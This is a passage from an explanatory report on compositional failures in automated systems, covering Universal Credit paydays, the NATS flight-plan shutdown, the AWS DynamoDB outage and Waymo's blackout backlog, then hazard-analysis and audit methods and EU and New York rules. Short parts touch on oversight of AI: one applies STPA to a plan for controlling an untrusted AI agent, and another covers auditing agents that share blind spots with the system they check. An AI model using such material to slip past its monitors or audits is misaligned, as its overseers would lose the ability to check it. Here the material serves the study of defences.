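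However, the tax authority's guidance tells employers who pay early to report the normal payday, not the actual one. A witness for the department relied on this guidance when she said pay could not move between periods "provided that the employer reports the correct contracted pay date". This interface assumption was wrong for these claimants. Even if every employer had followed the guidance, people whose contracts specified the last working day of the month might still have had two salaries in one period.

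An auditor could have found the failure with a calendar. She would need to compare the 2018 paydays of someone paid on the last working day of each month with the assessment periods for all 31 possible claim dates, which makes 372 periods. Claims dated from the 1st to the 28th give exactly one salary in every period, but claims dated the 29th, 30th or 31st do not. A tester who tried only a claim dated the 15th would have found nothing wrong.

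Lady Justice Rose called the shift in paydays "entirely predictable", since anyone can look up future weekends and bank holidays. Officials had noticed a similar shift in benefit payments in 2012, estimating that weekends and bank holidays would bring forward 30 million of them a year. The court found no evidence that anyone had warned the minister about salaries. Officials had discussed programming the system to flag large changes in earnings, but the scheme did not include this.

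The department had told the court that an automatic solution would cost at least £7.35 million. In October 2020, four months after the department lost the case, the government put forward legislation that lets it move a salary payment into a different assessment period, according to a minister's answer to the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. In the UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), an MP asked about compensation for past losses, and the minister replied that the remedy would apply to future cases. Some claimants have since challenged older decisions. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a judge set aside four decisions from 2020, two of them made before the Court of Appeal's ruling.

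### Two waypoints called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris shut down the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how. The airline's plan listed waypoints, named positions along a route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints and sent the longer list to NATS, which runs British air traffic control. NATS's software then had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.

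The software found the entry point. To find the exit, it searched the longer list for a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two that Eurocontrol had added and came to DVL, the code for Deauville in France. Eurocontrol had added Deauville too, but the original plan contained a different DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and calculated that the flight would leave Britain before entering it.

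The software then shut itself down, as its designers intended, so that it would not send controllers a false route. A backup took over, but it ran the same software and received the same plan, so it shut down as well. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 an hour for the software at busy times.

A second fault made recovery harder. The program that sent plans to the software kept each one at the front of its queue until the software confirmed processing it. The software always shut down before it could confirm this plan, so it received the plan again every time engineers reconnected the two programs. The review found that both programs were doing what their designers intended. NATS's engineers understood each program but not how the two worked together. They contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than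 four hours after the failure, and by its own estimate the company identified the solution within 30 minutes. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The NATS failure was only partly compositional, because one component contained a mistake. NATS had given the manufacturer a design guide that covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers left that logic out of the code. The 2018 version had a separate check that would have sent the flight plan to a person, but a 2021 rewrite removed it. NATS notes in its final report that not all of the guide's detailed steps were formal requirements. Whether the software broke its specification therefore depends on which document counts as the specification.

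NATS also argues that nobody could have tested every combination of conditions. Six had to occur together, and the system had processed 15 million plans since 2018 without a failure. But by the 3/*n* formula, 15 million successes show only that the failure rate is probably no more than one in five million. At about three million plans a year, that would still allow a shutdown every 20 months. The record is also weaker evidence because many of those plans went through the 2018 version, which could have processed the plan that caused the shutdown.

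A small model could have exposed the faulty search. It needs only four waypoints: one before Britain, the entry point, the exit point and one after Britain. If each can have any of three names and come from either the airline or Eurocontrol, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible routes. A program could quickly run the search on all of them, and some would reproduce the failure. The auditor would have to allow two waypoints to share a name, but the industry already knew of more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide with duplicate names.

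She could also have predicted the shutdown without knowing anything about waypoints. If the software shuts down when it cannot process a plan, and the backup runs the same software on the same plan, any such plan will stop both. When the review panel raised this, the manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have kept such a plan from reaching the backup. NATS and the manufacturer said the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. NATS also defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were. The panel still thought the system should have set the plan aside and carried on.

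### A plan deleted while in use

Amazon's outage began late on 19 October 2025 at the Northern Virginia data centres of AWS, its cloud business. DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on, lost its internet addresses there, so programs couldn't connect to it. The outage stopped or slowed many other services. Some people who phoned businesses that use Amazon's call-centre service heard a busy tone or silence.

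AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the programs that maintain these addresses. One, the Planner, regularly produces a plan that lists where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes much older plans. On the night of the outage, one Enactor was unusually slow. The sequence below uses invented plan numbers.

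| Step | Plan in use |
|---|---|
| (start) | 9 |
| The slow Enactor checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | 9 |
| A fast Enactor applies plan 20 | 20 |
| The slow Enactor applies plan 10 without checking again | 10 |
| The fast Enactor deletes old plans, including plan 10 | none |

The deletion removed all of DynamoDB's addresses in the region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could correct, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Each Enactor had followed its procedure. The slow one's check was correct at the time but out of date when it applied the plan. The clean-up was safe only if no Enactor would put a very old plan back into use. Amazon ran several Enactors for reliability, but this failure can happen only when there are at least two.

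*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) models one Planner and two Enactors, based on Amazon's account of the outage. The model checker found the fault after storing about 23,000 states. In its counterexample, the fast Enactor applies plan 4, the slow one replaces it with plan 3, and the fast one then deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the relevant steps indivisible, so that neither Enactor could act in the middle of the other's update.

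*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* describes how the computer scientist Murat Demirbas used ChatGPT to translate this model into another modelling language. The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single step. It showed no fault, because one Enactor always finished before another could begin. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the fault appeared. An auditor who had described an Enactor's work as one step would have found no fault in a system that could fail. To choose the right level of detail, she would have had to learn from Amazon's engineers that an Enactor can be delayed between its check and its update.

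Younas and Demirbas wrote their models after reading how the failure happened, so they knew which steps to separate and what to look for. Younas, who had no access to Amazon's internal designs, acknowledges this. A model built beforehand might have left out the delay or the clean-up.

The models also cover only the first part of the outage. Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. The program that manages Amazon's rented computers needs DynamoDB to renew a "lease" on each physical server every few minutes. Many leases ran out while DynamoDB was unavailable. When it returned, there were so many to renew that the attempts timed out and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

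Because of the delays, new computers came into service before they had received their network settings, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The system repeatedly removed them and brought them back, which overloaded the health checks. Amazon's customer support site also failed because of an interface assumption. Its designers had built it to bypass a source of account data if requests to that source failed. Instead, the source sent invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate users.

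An auditor would have needed different information to predict this later part. For the leases, she would have needed the number of servers, how long each renewal took and how long an attempt could run before timing out. Amazon has since said it will fix the fault in the Enactors, test how leases recover, and limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove at once.

### Many cars with the same question

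On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

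Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to company data that city officials cited at a hearing in March. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that video at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA.

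Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Whether it was compositional depends on what Waymo required of its remote workers. If they had to answer within a minute however many requests came in, they failed to meet their specification. If Waymo set no such limit, both the cars and the workers may have done what the company expected of them.

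An example with invented numbers shows how a cautious rule can lead to this. Suppose that 600 cars normally send a total of 60 requests an hour, and ten workers can each answer one a minute, or 600 an hour. If the cars send requests independently, the total will rarely go much above 80 an hour, so ten workers look like far more than enough. Now suppose the traffic lights go out across the city. Each car reaches 15 dark junctions an hour and asks for help at a tenth of them, which makes 900 requests an hour. The queue grows by 300 an hour, so a car that asks after one hour waits 30 minutes, and one that asks after two hours waits an hour.

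If the power cut had affected only a tenth of the cars, they would have sent 90 requests an hour, and the workers could easily have answered them along with the usual ones. Smaller power cuts therefore give little warning, because a lasting queue forms only when requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them. Waymo says its approach dated from its early days in service and had worked in smaller outages. A company director told the hearing that the cars also coped well early in this one, before requests built up in the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

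The calculation requires the size of the fleet, the number of junctions each car might meet, how often a car requests help, how long an answer takes, and the number of workers. Waymo could have measured or estimated all of these. But a model that treats each car separately would miss the problem, just as separate error rates can't show how often two reviewers miss the same case. It would also leave out the cars' effects on one another. Some of the stalled taxis blocked others, and Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, notes that clearing them may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats every car as independent.

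Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests during a blackout, but other events can also stop many cars at once. In July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the city's Independence Day celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

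### What was missing from each prediction

| Case | What was missing | Where an auditor could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | The calculation | The regulations, a calendar and employers' payroll practice |
| Air traffic control | The input: a route with two waypoints of the same name | The design guide and the list of waypoint names |
| Amazon, the deleted plan | The right level of detail | Engineers who knew how an Enactor applies a plan |
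| Amazon, the later collapse | The load during recovery | Numbers of servers and renewal times |
| Waymo | The load when many cars ask at once | Fleet size, request rates and staffing |

These cases give Perrow some support. Amazon's outage fits his description well, because one problem quickly led to others and the engineers had no procedure for an important part of it. In three of the four cases, a safety measure helped cause the harm. Amazon's extra Enactors made the deletion possible, the air traffic software shut down to protect controllers from false data, and Waymo's cars stopped to ask for confirmation. The Universal Credit failure was the easiest to calculate, but it is weak evidence against Perrow because adding up wages is hardly a complex system in his sense.

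Leveson's reply is stronger on prevention. A rule that no single flight plan may stop both copies of the software would have contained the failure without anyone having to anticipate the Devils Lake case. A limit on how much capacity health checks can remove would have reduced the later harm at Amazon, whatever made the checks fail. But someone has to realise that a limit is needed, and Amazon announced this one only after the outage.

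Even if an auditor could have calculated every one of these failures, Perrow could still say that nobody will predict all such accidents in advance. Showing that an accident was computable takes only one model that predicts it, and after the accident people know what to put in the model. An auditor working beforehand has to choose a model without knowing which accident it should reveal.

### How hindsight changes the test

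People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a historical conflict and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. The same bias could affect a judge who calls a failure predictable, or a modeller who finds it among a model's few thousand states.

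The small waypoint model relies on hindsight. It includes repeated names and separates the airline's waypoints from Eurocontrol's because both turned out to matter. An auditor in 2022 might instead have checked for misspelt names, missing altitudes or plans that arrived in the wrong order. The prediction that one bad plan would stop both copies of the system depends less on hindsight, because it follows from the design whatever is wrong with the plan.

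The people and organisations involved can also have reasons to exaggerate how foreseeable or unforeseeable an accident was. After an expensive failure, a company benefits if people believe nobody could have foreseen it, while someone seeking a remedy benefits if it looks obvious. Documents from before the accident are better evidence than either side's later account. For Universal Credit, these documents show that officials knew weekends would move benefit payments, but don't show that officials had considered salaries.

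The choice of cases is biased too. All four failures were large enough to attract public attention, and investigators, judges or engineers could explain them in some detail. A failure that nobody understood would not have made a useful example, so these cases probably make accidents look easier to compute in advance than they are. The cases can show that some serious failures were computable from information that existed beforehand, but not how common such failures are.

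These cases also don't show how many false alarms an audit would raise. An auditor who had warned about Universal Credit paydays might also have given a hundred false warnings, and the department would have had to investigate them all. Most of the loops that the fault-injection tool CSnake reported were false alarms.

A fairer test would give analysts the documents that existed before each accident, mixed with documents from similar systems that did not fail. Without knowing which systems had failed, the analysts would list the failures they expected, and researchers would count the correct predictions and the false alarms. Well-known accidents would be unsuitable because the analysts might recognise them, as might a language model trained on reports of them.

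## What audits examine, and how well their methods find these failures

An auditor working before any accident has to decide how much of the system to examine. As Rushby notes, American aviation regulators certify whole aeroplanes and engines, not the components inside them. (They also certify propellers, and they approve the design of many smaller parts, but that approval does not allow anyone to install the part in a particular aircraft.)

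According to Rushby, engineers can usually predict from the components how a system will behave most of the time. That is good enough for a music player that occasionally loses a playlist. But an aircraft has to be safe all the time, and unexpected interactions between components can make it unsafe, so regulators examine the components together, as installed in the specific aircraft.

Certifying the whole aircraft can miss these failures, especially after a change. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that Boeing had changed how its control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and that pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on both flights, so the crashes were only partly compositional.

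Aerospace also has dedicated audits of how components fit together. Outside auditors follow a published standard and test the whole system when a requirement concerns the whole system. Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits in AI, searching six databases in late 2024. After they removed duplicates and retracted papers, about 2,800 documents remained. Only 58 described audits of how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Some of the others were not about auditing AI, so 58 out of 2,800 is not the share of AI audits that examine connections.

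Even among the 58, about two thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Forty assessed technical performance, mostly the model's, and six checked whether the connections between components were compatible. One audit of "systems" for recognising skin cancer measured only the model's accuracy.

### Starting from each part's faults

Engineers were searching for failures on paper long before AI. The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, in the late 1940s. A team lists a system's components and the ways each could fail, then works out how each failure would affect the other components and the people who depend on the system. Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings and deal first with the failures that have the highest products.

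Part of an FMEA for the benefits agency might look like this, with invented ratings.

| Component and failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The income feed omits a payment | The agency pays someone over the limit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| The income feed reports a payment twice | The agency refuses someone who qualifies | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
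| The eligibility rule uses last year's limit | The agency refuses people just under the new limit | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

The team would deal with the omitted payment first, although it considers a wrongful refusal more severe. The ratings only rank failures, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning.

If the agency refuses a claimant because two four-weekly wages arrive in one month, no row in the FMEA table covers the case, since neither the feed nor the rule has failed. An experienced analyst might still think of the problem, but FMEA focuses on parts that break, usually one at a time.

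### Starting from harmful decisions

Leveson designed a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), partly to find accidents in which no component fails. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains how Leveson's approach applies to AI systems.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a family going without money it is entitled to. They then name the hazards, which are system conditions that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Here, one hazard is that the agency withholds the supplement from someone who qualifies. Dobbe points out that designers should define hazards as conditions they can partly control, so that they can turn each one into a requirement.

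Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. The eligibility rule controls the payments and uses earnings data from the income feed. Officers can overrule its decisions, and managers can change the rule if they hear about complaints.

They then ask how each decision could do harm. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider.

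| Type of harmful decision | Example | How it can happen when every component works |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agency does not pay someone who qualifies | Two four-weekly wages arrive in one month |
| An action causes harm | The agency demands a debt that nobody owes | It spreads a year's earnings evenly over twelve months |
| An action comes at the wrong time | The agency approves a claim after the claimant withdraws it | The approval and the cancellation cross |
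| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The agency keeps deducting repayments after the debt is cleared | Deductions are monthly, but the balance updates every quarter |

Finally, the analysts ask why a controller might make each harmful decision. Dobbe lists what a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. The eligibility rule has the wrong model, because it treats the payments in a month as that month's earnings. The analysts should then ask when the two differ, and might think of four-weekly wages, bonuses, back pay or salaries paid early before a bank holiday.

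The table makes the method look better than it is, because three of its four failures were already known. Dobbe's own example is also a known failure, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled how a false accusation would affect a family's finances and health, which would have led them to require a proper way to contest it. The requirement is sensible, but Dobbe derived it after the scandal.

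### What the comparisons found

In a controlled experiment in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led the students to more distinct safety requirements but took more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. This is some evidence that STPA prompts beginners to think of more requirements, but a longer list does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

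Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) found less difference between FMEA and STPA, which gave similar results when applied to the same system for avoiding collisions between cars. The team had published its STPA results earlier, so what it learned from that analysis may have helped with the FMEA.

Leveson and John Thomas report much stronger results in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They write that in every comparison they knew of, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. Hiding the accident is a good way to prevent hindsight from affecting the result. However, Leveson invented the method, and the handbook's summary doesn't count false alarms.

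Simon Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an AI agent that its developer does not fully trust. Mylius listed the harmful decisions that the people and software controlling the agent could make, and traced some of them to their causes. This suggested causes that a less structured analysis might have missed, but no second team analysed the plan without STPA for comparison.

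For automated decisions about people, nobody seems to have run a blind trial that also counts false alarms, like the one suggested for past accidents.

### Imagination and computation

FMEA and STPA both depend on what the analysts can imagine. STPA's questions lead them towards the eligibility rule's mistaken model, but someone still has to know that some employers pay every four weeks. Two teams can analyse the same diagram and produce different lists of possible failures, and neither team can tell from its own list what it has missed.

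A closure or a model checker instead works through everything that follows from a description of the system, so two auditors who start with the same description and forbidden outcomes get the same answer. The auditors still need imagination to write that description.

An auditor can use hazard analysis to find the assumptions that the computation lacks. Rushby describes finding assumptions as the counterpart of hazard analysis, because an assumption is the opposite of a hazard. An analyst who thinks of the hazard "a month can contain two paydays" can state the assumption "every month contains exactly one payday", which a program can then test against every pay schedule and a calendar.

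### Tracing effects from one organisation to the next

Even a good diagram may cover only one organisation. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh propose that audits follow effects through all the components and organisations involved, which they call a cascade. They presented the idea at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference.

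In one hypothetical case, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was briefly stressed.

An audit of the language model alone would not include the database or the outside service. An audit of the finished chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report, but not which step treated stress as a crisis. An auditor could trace the cascade by recording what each component received and sent on, and which organisation could have changed it. She could then tell the company what to fix and who should fix it.

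Each organisation usually sees only its own part, so the auditor needs cooperation from all of them. An AI agent may also choose its tools as it works, so the path she traces may change the next time it runs. Neumann and Singh add that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers. Their paper is a research proposal and doesn't test an audit of this kind. Tracing is also better suited to explaining a failure than to finding one, because the auditor sees only the cases she chooses to trace.

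### Auditors who share the system's blind spots

Auditors increasingly use AI agents, and an agent built on the same model as the system it examines may miss the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Respect | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
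| What the auditor's tools share with the system | The same model, version and software | No learned component, with separate access to the data |
| Who could have altered the evidence | The system's own account is the evidence | Protected hardware shows which program produced the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the system's own model to read the system's own account of its work, the audit gets 0.

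The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and tools on both sides, maps who controls and pays whom, compares the two sides' models and software, and grades the records. She then tests how the system behaves, a named person decides on the result, and the report gives all three grades. If a supplier will not disclose its model, the grade for shared tools can't exceed 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many faults an audit might miss when the auditing agent and the system share a model. They assume that each misses 10 per cent of faults, and that 90 per cent of those misses have a shared cause. The auditing agent then catches only about 9.9 per cent of the faults that the system missed. An internal audit team that reports 60 per cent of what its agent catches would report 5.9 per cent of the missed faults. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model raises this only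 to 8.9 per cent, even with better records. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records reports 51.6 per cent.

These percentages come from assumed values, not from audits. When the researchers tried other values, the 5.9 per cent figure ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The 51.6 per cent figure is probably optimistic for many tasks, because it assumes that only 5 per cent of misses still have a shared cause. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, agents running different vendors' models still failed together on most of the tasks where either failed. The general point, that an outside auditor with the same model may add little, is better supported than any of the numbers.

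An independent audit can still be badly designed. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on such an audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". Tamper-proof records can still omit the cases that matter, so the protocol requires each record to state which cases it covers and which it leaves out.

### What European law requires of the whole system

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help public authorities decide who gets benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness. Davis and colleagues report a criticism that the Act focuses on the risks of general-purpose models and neglects the systems built from them.

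The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to the system itself, as *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) explains. Article 9 requires the provider, normally the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it, to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and to test the system before release. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. If the system keeps learning, the provider must also deal with harmful feedback loops.

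The Act does address how parts combine. The provider must also document how the software components feed into one another, and once the system is in use, monitoring must cover its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for benefits, lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use when the requirements start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

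The same regulation strengthens a duty to share information that matters for compositional failures. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the provider has clearly prohibited such a change. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access they will provide, except for most free, open-source components. Regulators will be able to fine companies that break these rules. Such agreements could reveal interface assumptions, but suppliers can't disclose assumptions they haven't noticed.

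The Act still doesn't cover some combinations. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. If the benefits agency were in an EU country, the Act probably wouldn't cover its eligibility rule, which only adds up payments and compares the total with a limit. Two lenders could also each comply while their combined decisions treat borrowers unfairly, because neither is responsible for assessing the other.

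The Act doesn't prescribe a method for finding interactions either. *MARLA* (2026) notes that turning each obligation into a test or a procedure takes legal, technical and practical knowledge, which is often split between separate teams. According to *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), many current assessment frameworks treat an AI system as a single block. A provider using such a framework could easily overlook the connections that the Act requires it to document.

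Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 to show that the system meets the requirements. Providers of benefits and lending systems carry out this assessment themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. For AI in regulated products, the July regulation makes clear that manufacturers can sometimes rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment, although the paper describes outside assessment as compulsory for all such AI.

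The EU AI Act works very differently from aviation regulation. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act relies on standards and conformity assessment, and no public authority has to evaluate and authorise each system. The whole system is assessed, but usually by the organisation that wants to release it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Whether a supplier's update to its model counts as substantial depends on whether the provider planned for the change and whether it affects compliance.

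### A law that audits one tool at a time

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Each audit covers only one tool. The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark.

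Suppose an employer uses one tool to screen applications and another to score interviews. Each tool passes 60 per cent of the men and 51 per cent of the women who reach it, a ratio of 0.85. That is above 0.8, the traditional threshold for concern in American hiring. But only 36 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women pass both, so the ratio for the whole process is about 0.72.

An auditor can get this figure by multiplying the two published ratios if the second tool's ratio is based on people who passed the first. If it is based on other employers' applicants, the auditor needs to follow the same applicants through both tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the law defines an auditor's independence only by who the auditor is, and doesn't cover whether the auditor's tools share a model with the tool being audited.

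### When a result stops applying

In safety engineering, a company often presents its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume known ways of failing and a design that stays fixed after approval, but that an outside supplier's model updates can change the system after approval.

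Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching each test result and its test conditions to a digital fingerprint of the exact component tested. Software can then detect when a result no longer matches the component in use. The software also combines the components' results by rule and blocks a release that falls short.

The rules for combining scores need as much scrutiny as the results. In one of Zhao's examples, two models that vote together have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair 0.6. That may be too high if each score is the share of cases the model gets right under attack. Both models might be right on only 40 per cent of cases, and the pair could be wrong whenever they disagree, which would make its score 0.4.

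The table below shows what each method for finding compositional failures requires, what it can establish, and when an auditor must repeat it.

| Way of finding failures | What the auditor must be given | What it can establish | Change that makes the result lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about combined guarantees | Each component's guarantee, and proof that the theorem's conditions hold | A limit for the whole system | A new component, or a broken condition such as reused noise |
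| Closure of a list of capabilities | All capabilities, the rules for combining them, and the forbidden outcomes | Whether the listed rules can lead to a forbidden outcome | Any added or removed capability or rule |
| Model checking | Each component's states, messages and possible delays | Whether any order of events in the model breaks a stated rule | New behaviour or timing, or more copies than the model covers |
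| Joint runs | The same realistic cases for every component, with correct answers | A limit on how often the components fail together | A new model version, or a different mix of cases |
| Searching the assembled system | A working copy, and a way to recognise failures | Particular failures, but not their absence | Any change that could affect behaviour, including a repair |
| Counting failure-free trials | Randomly chosen realistic cases, with correct answers | An upper limit on the failure rate | Any change to the system or its users |
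| FMEA or STPA | A description of the system, and people who know how it works in practice | A list of plausible failures | A new component, connection or use |
| Records of past failures | Detailed reports from similar systems | Where to look first | A new design that fails in different ways |
| Tracing a cascade | Records from every organisation involved | How a particular result came about | A different path, such as an agent's choice of a new tool |
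| Certifying the whole system | The complete design, the finished system and the power to refuse approval | That this version meets the regulator's requirements | A design change that the regulator has not approved |
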